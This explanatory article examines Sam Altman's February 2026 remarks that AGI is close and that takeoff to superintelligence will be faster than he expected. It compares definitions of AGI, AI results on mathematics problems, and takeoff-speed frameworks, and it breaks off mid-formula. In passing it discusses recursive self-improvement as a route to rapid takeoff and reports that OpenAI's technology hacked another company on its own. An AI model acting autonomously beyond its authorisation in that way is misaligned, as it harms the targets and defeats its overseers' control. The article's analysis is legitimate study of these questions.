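# Sam Altman's February 2026 remarks on a faster AI takeoff and on AI speeding up OpenAI's research

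## What Altman said at Express Adda

Sam Altman is the co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On 20 February 2026, in a public interview in New Delhi, he said that artificial general intelligence was "pretty close", that superintelligence was "not that far off", and that he expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought". News reports added that AI was already speeding up OpenAI's own research. Together, the remarks suggest an argument that people have debated for decades, that AI will not stay at the human level for long after reaching it because AI speeds up AI research.

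Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or beats people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ, and AGI arrives sooner under looser ones. Superintelligence is AI that clearly outperforms the best people, or whole organisations of them, at almost all such work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, so a faster takeoff is a shorter or steeper one, whatever year it begins. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Fortune (2025) had earlier quoted Altman calling the help that scientists already get from AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he acknowledged that this was not AI "completely autonomously updating its own code".

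### The interview

Altman was president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019 and co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, according to the speaker biography in Webex's *Frontier Models & AI*. He had come to New Delhi for the India AI Impact Summit, held from 16 to 20 February. In his speech there on 19 February, he warned that superintelligence could soon do his job better than he does (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*).

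Express Adda, a live event held by the newspaper The Indian Express, took place the next day. *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the date as Friday 20 February. Anant Goenka of The Indian Express put about forty questions to Altman in what was part interview and part rapid-fire game. The questions covered India's startups, China, jobs, data centres' water use, and whether Altman and Elon Musk might be friends again. The remarks about takeoff, AGI and superintelligence fall within a little over three minutes of the hour-long conversation.

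A video of the full interview is on YouTube. Four days later, Express Audio released an edited podcast version, *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), which runs 50 minutes and 28 seconds. The best-known press account, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, gives a time stamp for each remark. These must refer to the video, since the latest, 55:26, is past the end of the podcast.

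### The remarks in the order he made them

Altman made the takeoff remark first, at 38:45, in answer to a question about someone else's resignation. He discussed AGI at 41:07 and superintelligence at 41:53. The Decoder's article puts AGI first, then superintelligence, then takeoff. The order matters because his superintelligence remark relied on his takeoff remark.

The person who resigned was Mrinank Sharma, who had led the safeguards research team at Anthropic, a rival AI company that makes the Claude models. According to Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry*, the team worked on AI misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and the prevention of catastrophe. Sharma left shortly before the summit, warning that the "world is in peril" and citing pressures to set aside "what matters most". He planned to take a degree in poetry.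 The Tribune attributed the peril to "the unchecked acceleration of artificial intelligence", a phrase it uses as its own, not as a quotation from Sharma.

Goenka put all this to Altman loosely. According to VibeCodeHQ's *Sam Altman*, a write-up from the day of the interview, the question was about someone who had decided that AI safety work was hopeless and wanted to go and write poetry. Altman began with the part he agreed with, which was "the inside view at the companies" of what was going to happen. He said that the world was not prepared and that extremely capable models were coming soon. He then said, "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought," and called that "stressful and anxiety-inducing".

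In his quoted remarks, Altman agreed with an outlook. He did not endorse the decision to resign or address Sharma's complaint about pressure to set aside what matters most, which concerns how people behave inside an AI company, not how fast the technology moves. The sources also present his wording differently. The longer summary in Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026) has him saying "like the world is not prepared", and the "like" makes the sentence read as a description of how things look from inside the labs. VibeCodeHQ prints it as a separate sentence, which reads as Altman's own flat verdict. He endorsed the thought either way, but the words used in the headlines began as his account of a view common among people at AI companies, not as an announcement about OpenAI.

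VibeCodeHQ's writer took the casual setting as a sign that Altman meant what he said, because he was answering a side question with no prepared text about risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly survey of AI news, also judged that Altman was "telling the truth here as he sees it". The setting is only modest evidence of his sincerity, since Altman had talked about superintelligence from the summit stage a day earlier and so hardly had to improvise on the subject.

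A little over two minutes later, Altman corrected his host on timing. He had said that superintelligence, not AGI, was a few years away. AGI, he said, was "pretty close at this point". According to Stellar Moments' summary, his reason was that existing systems could already do new research independently, build complex software, and act as doctors, lawyers and scientists, and that people had got used to it. Earlier in the interview he had illustrated the same progress with recent results in mathematics. *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (Tech Newsday, 2026) also reports him saying that even six years before, most people would have dismissed the idea of AI doing original research on its own.

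VibeCodeHQ left out the correction and reported that Altman had "historically placed" AGI a few years out and now felt it was close. This makes a mix-up in the question look like a revised forecast. Altman said his view of the takeoff had changed, but the correction itself gives no reason to think his date for AGI had.

"Given what I now expect to be a faster takeoff," Altman said, "I think super intelligence is not that far off." This forecast has two premises, that AGI is near and that the time between AGI and superintelligence will be short. If the second is wrong, superintelligence could be far off even if AGI is as close as he thinks. Altman gave no figure more specific than "a few years", and he did not say how long a takeoff he had originally expected or how long he expected now. He had written in his June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that "the takeoff has started", so by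 his own account he was revising the speed of a takeoff already under way.

Altman expected society to change more slowly than the technology. NE Herald, in *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs*, quotes him as saying of employment that "the change won't be as fast as some people in society predict." According to Stellar Moments, his reason was that society has more inertia than people in the AI industry assume. At the same event, he also said that AI would make "big categories of jobs" obsolete. These statements are consistent if "takeoff" refers to what AI systems can do and leaves open how quickly employers, hospitals or governments adopt them.

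### The missing sentence about OpenAI's own research

The claim that AI was speeding up OpenAI's research is supported by much less text than the other claims. The Decoder reports, with the time stamp 41:07, that technology OpenAI already uses internally "is speeding up development so much that AGI is 'pretty close'". Only the words "pretty close" are Altman's, and the rest is the reporter's paraphrase. Elsewhere in the article, the reporter uses the weaker verb "suggesting".

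| Remark | Time in the video | Accounts that quote his words |
|---|---|---|
| The takeoff will be faster than he originally thought | 38:45 | The Decoder, VibeCodeHQ, Stellar Moments |
| AGI is "pretty close" | 41:07 | The Decoder, VibeCodeHQ, Stellar Moments, Tech Newsday |
| Superintelligence is "not that far off" | 41:53 | The Decoder, VibeCodeHQ |
| AI used inside OpenAI is speeding up development | 41:07 | none; The Decoder paraphrases |

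Zvi refers to a full transcript, but it has not turned up, and Express Audio has the recording without a transcript. Altman's exact words on this point are therefore unconfirmed. He may well have said something close to the paraphrase in a sentence that the other writers left out. It is also possible that The Decoder combined his answer at 41:07, which Stellar Moments describes as being about AI's ability to do research, with news that came from OpenAI and not from the interview. The Decoder mentions a few lines later that OpenAI had recently credited its coding model, Codex 5.3, with helping to develop itself.

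The Decoder makes a similar leap about unreleased models. It reports that Altman suggested OpenAI already had models beyond what the public could use, but the quotation it offers, "We're going to have extremely capable models soon", is in the future tense. Someone could say this whether they already had a strong model or only expected to have one.

Without the sentence missing from the record, it is unclear whether Altman meant an AI that can do research or one that makes a company's research go faster. An AI could do research but be too slow, expensive or unreliable to speed up the company's work. It is also unclear how large a speed-up he meant, or whether it covered writing code or the progress of the models as a whole. No quoted sentence gives a cause for the faster takeoff either. He may have reasoned that the takeoff will be fast because AI is speeding up AI research. That is a reasonable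 reconstruction and fits the 2025 passage in Fortune, where he imagined doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, but the interview quotes don't confirm it. Evidence from inside and outside OpenAI can show whether AI really was speeding up the company's research, regardless of how Altman phrased it.

### How the remarks changed as they spread

The larger outlets mostly covered other parts of the conversation. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman called claims about ChatGPT's water use "completely untrue, totally insane", and said the interview took place at the summit itself. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes criticism of his comparison between the energy needed to train an AI and the energy needed to raise a human being. Smaller sites passed on the remarks about takeoff and research, often in articles visibly modeled on The Decoder's.

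Provenance Brief (2026) carried the item on 21 February under The Decoder's headline, kept the verb "suggested", and filed it as "Research", with a standing note advising readers to check the methodology and sample size. Machine Brief's *OpenAI's Altman* also kept "suggested", but said the internal models were "driving research at an unprecedented pace". Winsome Marketing's *Sam Altman Says AGI is "Pretty Close" and the World "Isn't Ready"* said Altman "confirmed" the acceleration, which it described as "a recursive loop". Its headline also puts "Isn't Ready" in quotation marks, although the accounts that quote him at length have "not prepared".

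*The Era of Accelerated Takeoff* (2026), from 22 February, departs furthest from Altman's quoted words. In its account, he "revealed" a new phase of recursive self-improvement in which OpenAI's systems are "actively designing their successors". None of his quoted words come near this. The differences between the versions are also larger than their similar vocabulary suggests. "Speeding up development" is true if an engineer finishes a job sooner with a coding tool. A recursive loop needs the gains from one model to carry over into building the next, which then yields further gains. Systems that design their successors would have to decide what to build, and a company could leave those decisions to its human researchers even while AI wrote most of the code.

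Tech Newsday's changes are milder. It applies "stressful and anxiety-inducing" to the current pace of development, though Altman was describing the coming takeoff, and it combines the interview with statements from his summit speech. Readers could easily think he gave it all as a single forecast.

Taken apart, the remarks and the paraphrase contain several claims, and each could be true while the others are false:

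1. AGI is close. How much this asserts depends on the definition, and by Altman's own reasoning it rests largely on things AI could already do.
2. Superintelligence is a few years away.
3. Altman's expectations about takeoff have changed. This is a claim about him, and his earlier writing can confirm it or not.
4. AI was making OpenAI's research faster in February 2026. Here the size of the effect matters as much as its existence, and so does the kind of work it applied to.
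5. Faster research of this kind will make the takeoff fast. No quoted sentence states this link, yet most retellings depend on it.
6. People inside the AI companies can see what is coming better than people outside. Altman took this for granted when he appealed to "the inside view", and he is himself an insider with a company to run.

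## What "AGI is pretty close" and "superintelligence is not that far off" mean

Altman does not define AGI in any of his quoted remarks from New Delhi. By some definitions in use at the time, AGI had already arrived, and by others, AI was little more than halfway there. So people could agree on everything the systems could do and still disagree about whether AGI was "pretty close".

### Definitions that would make the claim true or false

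OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is demanding because valuable work includes nursing, plumbing and selling houses as well as programming, so an AI could excel at desk work and still fall short. "Highly autonomous" also rules out a system that needs a person to set up every task and check every result. The standard is about ability, not adoption, but it is hard to show that AI outperforms people at a job before anyone has let it do the job. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) left open whether AI met economic definitions of AGI, for lack of evidence that it was replacing labour.

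OpenAI and its investor Microsoft have reportedly considered a cruder economic test, which defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, *A Definition of AGI*, 2025). Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

Their own definition sets the economy aside and measures the mind. An AI counts as AGI, for them, if its mental range and skill are at least those of "a well-educated adult". To make this testable they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on human test scores. They split intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each:

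- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Graders give an AI tasks like those in human intelligence tests, and a total score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, seven out of ten in reasoning, and zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia. They also concede that weighting the abilities equally is only one reasonable choice. Since they left out physical skills and specialised job knowledge, a system could reach 100% and still not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI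 had newer models by the time Altman spoke, so the 57% score is slightly out of date for the systems he had in mind, but 43 points is a lot to close in a few months.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment piece published in Nature in the same month as the interview, argued that AGI was already here rather than close. Erika Johnson, who summarised the piece for the University of California San Diego, where the four academics work, describes three tiers of evidence, from lowest to highest: basic literacy and adequate conversation; expert work, such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues judged that the best language models had passed the lower two tiers, and that this was enough, because nobody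 expects a person to revolutionise science to count as generally intelligent. In their view, general intelligence requires neither a body nor autonomy, and the claim about autonomy contradicts OpenAI's charter.

*Turing cycles (2026)*, a blog post written in reply, objects that they treat "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. The difference matters for Altman's claim too. Almost any adult has general intelligence, but people have come to expect far more of AGI, including mass automation and new science. Proving that AI has general intelligence therefore doesn't show that these consequences are near.

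According to Aguilera Briones, the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In the 2025 competition built on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, the best entry solved 24% of a private set that people find easy. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme rates how well a system performs separately from how broad its abilities are, and accounts differ on where it places the leading language models. Aguilera Briones writes that it puts them at "Emerging AGI", the lowest level, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI (2026)* describes it as ranking them as "Competent" narrow AI and not as AGI of any kind.

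Aguilera Briones took a claim much like that of Chen and colleagues, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checked it against each family of definitions. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. The result is one person's careful reading of evidence from 2024 and 2025, not an experiment. The paper's more lasting point is that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also decides when people can announce its arrival, and the announcement can move company valuations and trigger regulation. Altman runs a company that raises money on the promise of AGI, and he has often changed what he means by the word.

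### How Altman has used the word

At the New York Times DealBook event in December 2024, Altman told the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin that AGI would come sooner than most people think "and it will matter much less". Heath, in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, took this as an attempt to manage expectations, since OpenAI had said less than two years earlier that AGI could "elevate humanity". Altman may have begun to use the word for something more modest, which would arrive sooner, or he may have kept the old meaning and concluded that society would absorb even a very capable system slowly. Either way, he had moved the dramatic consequences from AGI to superintelligence, which he placed a long way beyond AGI.

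Altman's use of these terms stayed loose through 2025. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that ChatGPT was in some sense "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived" because hundreds of millions of people relied on it every day. That describes power through reach rather than intelligence. In a livestream later that year, OpenAI (2025) presented its goal as a "personal AGI" that people could use anywhere with their own tools and services, which makes AGI sound like a product. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, a Conversations with Tyler interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said GPT-3 had offered a first glimmer of "the spiritual Turing test". Unlike the ordinary Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in a text conversation, this version has no judge or pass mark.

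Altman again described AGI as close in Forbes' *The Alchemist of AI* (2026), Richard Nieva's profile of him for the February/March issue. He told Nieva that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he withdrew this, calling it "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", a phrase that Techmeme's *A profile of Sam Altman* quotes in its summary. He conceded that literal AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably not a big one. The Verge reported the exchange under the headline *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

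The correction is the best available guide to what Altman meant in New Delhi. If literal AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs, "pretty close" was a forecast that OpenAI or its rivals would soon make them, not a claim that somebody had already built AGI. Altman did not list the breakthroughs in the passages quoted from the profile. An obvious candidate is continual learning, for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on a podcast in March 2026 that it was "the thing that we're building".

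### The argument he gave at Express Adda

According to Tech Newsday and Stellar Moments, Altman in effect argued in New Delhi that AI already does original research and complex programming, that people six years earlier would have dismissed the idea, and that people now miss how close this is to AGI only because they are used to it.

The appeal to the people of 2020 works only if, besides reacting with disbelief, they would have called such a system general. Perhaps they would have. But a person who can prove a new theorem can also remember last week's conversation and follow the plot of a film, so someone in 2020 who heard about the theorem would have assumed the system could do those things too. They would then have called it general because of a mistaken guess about what it could do.

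Defenders of Altman's view answer that critics keep raising their standards. Johnson reports Chen and colleagues' complaint that people now demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries from AI, none of which they demand from one another. The complaint has some merit, and Hendrycks and colleagues also call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost". They responded by writing down a fixed definition, and GPT-5 still fell far short of it. The reluctance to say "AGI" therefore comes partly from shifting standards and partly from a real shortfall.

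The claim about research and programming has a different problem, because success at a task can hide how the system achieved it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a model uses a strength to make up for a weakness. A model that cannot form lasting memories can reread a huge amount of text, such as a whole codebase, each time it works. A model with unreliable recall can look facts up. They argue that this is expensive and fails on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Much professional work needs that kind of context, including the work of the doctors and lawyers on Altman's list. Answering a medical question well, for example, is only part of treating a patient over a year.

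An employer might reply that if the software runs, it hardly matters whether the programmer remembered the code or reread it. The employer is right by the charter's definition, which requires AI to outperform people but not to resemble them. The disagreement is then an empirical one about how much the workarounds can achieve. OpenAI was working on this in February 2026 by training a model to think for many hours at a time and stay reliable.

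Altman's remaining claim is that people have simply got used to AI, which he had also observed in his essay the year before. This is plausible as psychology but weak as evidence about AGI. People who use a system every day also find out where it fails, and that knowledge may explain some of their lack of excitement. Altman's best support here is his June 2025 prediction that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", which proved correct in mathematics.

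Even if every step holds, the argument supports a stronger conclusion than Altman's. If AI already does what people in 2020 would have called AGI, and people fail to notice only because they are used to it, then AGI is already here. Altman said it was close, so he evidently thought something was still missing. That fits what he told Forbes about breakthroughs, but it fits poorly with the idea that the doubters are merely jaded.

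### How many First Proof problems the model solved

His main example of AI doing new research was a test called First Proof. Eleven leading mathematicians, including a Fields Medal winner, wrote its ten problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. The problems came from their own work. They released the questions on 5 February 2026 and the answers on 13 February, according to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. The mathematicians had already solved all ten problems but held back the answers so that no model could have been trained on them, although Stellar Moments and VibeCodeHQ both describe the problems as unsolved.

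Altman told his audience that a model had solved seven of the ten problems, but OpenAI's own count was lower. Pachocki first claimed six and then withdrew one. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), an update published on 20 February, the day of the interview, gave at least five proofs a high chance of being correct, those for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. OpenAI now thought its proof for problem 2 was wrong. Several others were still under review, and Altman may have been counting some of these or remembering an earlier, more hopeful tally.

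Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* later reported that five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct, fewer than the earlier figure of seven. Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, seemed to have six, though experts disagreed about one. The two systems succeeded on partly different problems, so AI had at least partially solved as many as eight of the ten. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not directly involved in the project, had told Scientific American in February that he expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models. He later called the overall performance "higher than I expected".

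Five out of ten is still an impressive score. OpenAI noted that at least a couple of the problems had stayed open for years before their authors solved them, and guessed that a university department in the right fields might solve many of the ten in a week. James R. Lee, a researcher at the company, said the model solved problems 9 and 10 early in its training and at least three more as training continued.

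The word "independently" is harder to defend. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. They also asked it to expand proofs after expert feedback, passed drafts between it and ChatGPT for checking, and in some cases picked the best of several attempts. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* points out that the rules forbade human help, and calls the effort a "chaotic sprint". OpenAI conceded that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be. Nature adds that the First Proof team never officially verified the February results, and that outsiders could not check how much help any model had received.

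The organisers ran a second round with new unpublished problems and tighter controls. In June, judges at Harvard graded the answers without knowing where they came from and passed AI solutions to seven of the ten problems. Some were flawless and others needed small repairs. AI thus reached Altman's number about four months after he gave it, though on a different set of problems.

### What AI mathematics had achieved by late 2026

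First Proof tested AI on problems that experts had already solved. In May 2026 an OpenAI model went further and disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős had offered a prize for a solution, which he raised to $500 in 1995. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, called the result a "spectacular solution", The Washington Post reported. Sébastien Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, told the Post that a general model not tuned for mathematics produced the solution without human input. The Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, but mathematicians can check the proof themselves. By the end of the year AI had also settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

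Bubeck's remark about a general model matters for AGI because a machine that only does mathematics, however well, would be no more general than a chess program. The case for generality is stronger if the model that settles an eighty-year-old problem also answers questions about cooking and contract law, though how much stronger depends on the definition of AGI.

| Definition | What a famous proof adds |
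|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Strong evidence about one small occupation |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: the abilities of a well-educated adult | Nothing under mathematics, where GPT-5 already had full marks; possibly some points for reasoning |
| Chollet: efficiency at acquiring new skills | Little, unless one knows how much training the skill took |
| Chen and colleagues: tiers of performance | Evidence for the highest tier, in one field |

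The row for Hendrycks and colleagues reflects their aim of measuring the breadth of an educated adult. Their mathematics component runs from arithmetic to calculus, so an AI that overturns a conjecture of Erdős gets the same mark as one that would do well in a first-year university course. One could call this a defect of the score, but it follows from measuring breadth, since extraordinary depth in one subject does not make up for a lack of memory.

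AI's mathematical results in 2026 therefore support Altman under definitions of AGI based on performance at hard intellectual tasks, and by those definitions "pretty close" was if anything cautious. They don't settle whether AGI is close under the definition in OpenAI's charter, because most paid work is unlike mathematics. Proofs are unusually easy to check, and mathematicians don't need to do physical work, deal with customers or keep track of recent events in an office.

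### Superintelligence and the forecast for 2028

Definitions of superintelligence vary less than definitions of AGI, but still enough to change a predicted arrival date. Hendrycks and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, AI that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". In the 2025 livestream, Pachocki set a lower bar, systems "smarter than all of us on a large number of critical axes", and thought these might be less than a decade away. An AI that was superhuman at mathematics, programming and biology but had a poor memory could meet Pachocki's description without meeting Bostrom's.

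Altman has mostly defined superintelligence by naming people it would outperform. In his summit speech of 19 February, as reported by Outlook Business, he said that a superintelligence could at some point run a major company better than any executive, or do better research than the best scientists. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) covers a September 2025 interview in which he used a related test, whether AI could make scientific discoveries that people could not make on their own. The Erdős result falls just short of that test, because mathematicians' failure to find the answer for eighty years doesn't prove that they never could have.

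The test of running a company is much harder to apply. A chief executive's decisions take years to play out, luck strongly affects the results, and there is no way to rerun the same years with a different chief executive for comparison. The test for scientists is more practical, at least in fields where others can check the results. Altman joined the two with "or", so on a generous reading, passing the research test alone would be enough.

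He told the summit that OpenAI might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence". That is nearly two decades before the median date for high-level machine intelligence in the expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites. The word "early" makes the forecast less definite. Altman said that a superintelligence would outdo executives and scientists "at some point on its development curve", so an early version might not yet do either. If a system in 2028 were excellent at science but very poor at management, he could fairly say that his forecast had come true, and a critic using Bostrom's definition could fairly say that it had not. His remark at Express Adda the next day, that superintelligence was a few years away, is just as loose and also depends on how short the takeoff turns out to be.

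In the most quoted line of the speech, Altman said that if OpenAI was right, data centres could hold most of the world's "intellectual capacity" by the end of 2028. He called this an extraordinary statement and added that "of course we could be wrong", but thought it deserved serious consideration.

He gave no unit for intellectual capacity, and the claim's meaning depends on the unit. If it is arithmetic, machines overtook people decades ago. If it is hours of competent professional work, the answer depends on how many copies of a model the world's chips can run and how fast each copy works. The 2028 claim could then come true without superintelligence, because a very large number of merely competent copies could do more work than people do, even if none could outthink a good scientist. Superintelligence could also arrive while the claim was still false, if one data centre housed a system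 better than any human researcher but people elsewhere still did most of the world's thinking.

Later in the year Altman began using an even vaguer term, "the singularity", which is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that people can no longer understand or control it. In July, days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported that he thought this point had been reached. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that on a podcast released on 6 December he put humanity "on the eve of the singularity". Read literally, the event had moved from the past to the future in under five months. Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, so no one could determine by observation which statement was right.

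## What "a faster takeoff" means, and how Altman's view changed

In New Delhi, Altman called the takeoff "faster" without saying how long it would take or what he was comparing it with. His earlier and later statements allow a fair guess at both, but they need careful reading because researchers use "takeoff" in several senses and Altman has used more than one.

### Where a takeoff starts and ends

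Bostrom gave the classic definition of takeoff speed in *Superintelligence* (2014). He measured the time between a machine reaching roughly human-level general intelligence and a machine far surpassing it. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A company that went from AGI to superintelligence in eighteen months would count as a moderate takeoff by this definition, though most governments would find that alarmingly quick.

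Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then worked at OpenAI, proposed a different test, based on world economic output, in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. The takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Otherwise, the takeoff is fast. An economy that grows 3% a year needs about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. If world output doubled between 2030 and 2034 and then again during 2035, Christiano would call the takeoff slow, even though the economy would be changing faster than ever before. The test distinguishes whether moderately capable AI has time to transform the economy before extremely capable AI arrives.

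In a 2023 report, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff a third way, as the time it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. A task counts if AI could do it, even if employers still pay people to do it.

Davidson's period ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins, since an AI that can do every cognitive task is AGI by almost any definition. So before AGI exists, a takeoff can be nearly over by Davidson's measure but cannot have started by Bostrom's. The difference is important for interpreting Altman, who has said both that the takeoff is under way and that AGI is still to come.

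### Speed, dates and jumps

It is easy to hear "a faster takeoff" as "AGI is coming sooner". Three imaginary futures show why these are different claims.

| | AGI arrives | Superintelligence arrives | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | January 2028 | January 2029 | 1 year |
| Future B | January 2028 | January 2038 | 10 years |
| Future C | January 2037 | January 2038 | 1 year |

AGI arrives on the same date in futures A and B. In B, people then have ten years with human-level AI in which to test it, pass laws about it and find out how it goes wrong. In A they have one year, which is less time than many laws take to pass. Future C has the same one-year takeoff as A, but it starts nine years later. People in C have longer to prepare, but they still have only one year to react once AGI arrives.

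Superintelligence arrives on the same date in Futures B and C, so a forecast of that date alone doesn't show how fast the takeoff will be. In his best-known forecast, from September 2024, Altman gave only a rough date, writing that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, pointed out how loose this was, since 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 days is nearly fourteen. That range runs from 2030 to 2038 and is consistent with a takeoff of any length. By February 2026 Altman was talking about a couple of years. Either an earlier AGI or a shorter takeoff could explain the change.

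Speed is also different from suddenness. Suppose superintelligence arrives a year after AGI. It could come through twelve monthly models, each somewhat better than the last, or through eleven months of very little progress and then one discovery that produces it. Only the gradual path would let researchers study each system before the next one appears.

The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* describes how OpenAI went from expecting AGI to arrive in a sudden jump to seeing it as a gradual progression, and how it reinterpreted its old decision to hold back the language model GPT-2 in that light. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputed this history, arguing that the company had released GPT-2 in stages, which was already the gradual approach. The disagreement was about sudden jumps, and a company that doesn't expect one can still expect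 the whole progression to take only a year.

### From "decades away" to "a small number of years"

Altman wrote about takeoff before OpenAI existed, but had no settled view on its speed. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post, he warned that progress might look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical". He added in brackets that it might instead be so gradual that people would barely notice. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he judged that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably still decades away".

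Takeoff speed was an issue for OpenAI from the start. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), written just after the launch, argued that the lab's plan to share its technology made most sense if AI "saunters lazily" past the human level. Many groups would then have roughly equal systems, so none could use sole possession of one to dominate the rest. In a "hard takeoff", where AI passes the human level abruptly, openness would mean that the most careless developer could get there first.

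In February 2023, OpenAI favored a slower takeoff. Altman wrote in the company's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe" and that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to adapt. He added that many people at OpenAI thought a short timeline with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoffs.

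The 2023 argument that a short timeline would be safer was partly about coordination between AI developers and partly about what researchers call a compute overhang. If AGI arrives late, the world will have had years to accumulate chips, and whoever finds the missing idea can run it on an enormous scale at once, whereas if AGI arrives early, progress has to wait for new hardware. OpenAI's later conduct is in tension with this argument. By 2026 Altman was describing the industry's computing build-out as the most expensive infrastructure project the world had ever undertaken, and by the 2023 reasoning, all those chips would make a takeoff faster.

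Altman's 2023 essay called a slow takeoff safest, though it was mixed on whether to expect one. He described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and thought progress might continue at the past decade's rate for a long time. But he also wrote, three years before Express Adda, that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition with a slow start would probably go "pretty quickly in the final stages".

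Even so, his comparisons from that year suggest patience. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he likened GPT-4 to the earliest computers, which were also slow and buggy but pointed towards something important, "even though it took a few decades to evolve". The analogy wasn't a prediction, but someone who expected superintelligence within five years would probably have picked a different one.

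Altman's slowest-sounding forecast came at the DealBook event in December 2024, where Heath quotes him as expecting "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence". About a month later, he reportedly said that a fast takeoff seemed more plausible than it had a couple of years before, and that it would take "a small number of years rather than a decade". The likely source is an episode of the podcast *Re:Thinking* released on 6 January 2025. *Sam Altman says the kid he's expecting soon will never be smarter* (Dyos, 2025) covers that episode without mentioning the takeoff remark, but does report Altman's expectation that AI agents would one day do work that normally needs "a whole organization over many years".

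"A long continuation" and "a small number of years" are hard to reconcile unless three or four years counts as long. Between the two occasions, OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model, which may have changed his mind. He was also speaking to a different audience. At DealBook he was telling business people that AGI would matter less than they feared, and a long wait for superintelligence supported that message.

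The January remark is still the clearest estimate Altman has given of how long a takeoff would last. It describes a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. Altman has never said he expects a takeoff close to the days or hours that Bostrom called fast.

### A smooth curve can be steep

In June 2025 Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, whose title sounds like a retreat from the idea of a fast takeoff. He wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and described progress as an exponential that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve".

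His description of exponentials is correct, but it is no guide to speed. Suppose that some measure of AI ability doubles every *d* months, so that its level after *t* months is

A(t) = A(0) × 2^(t/d).

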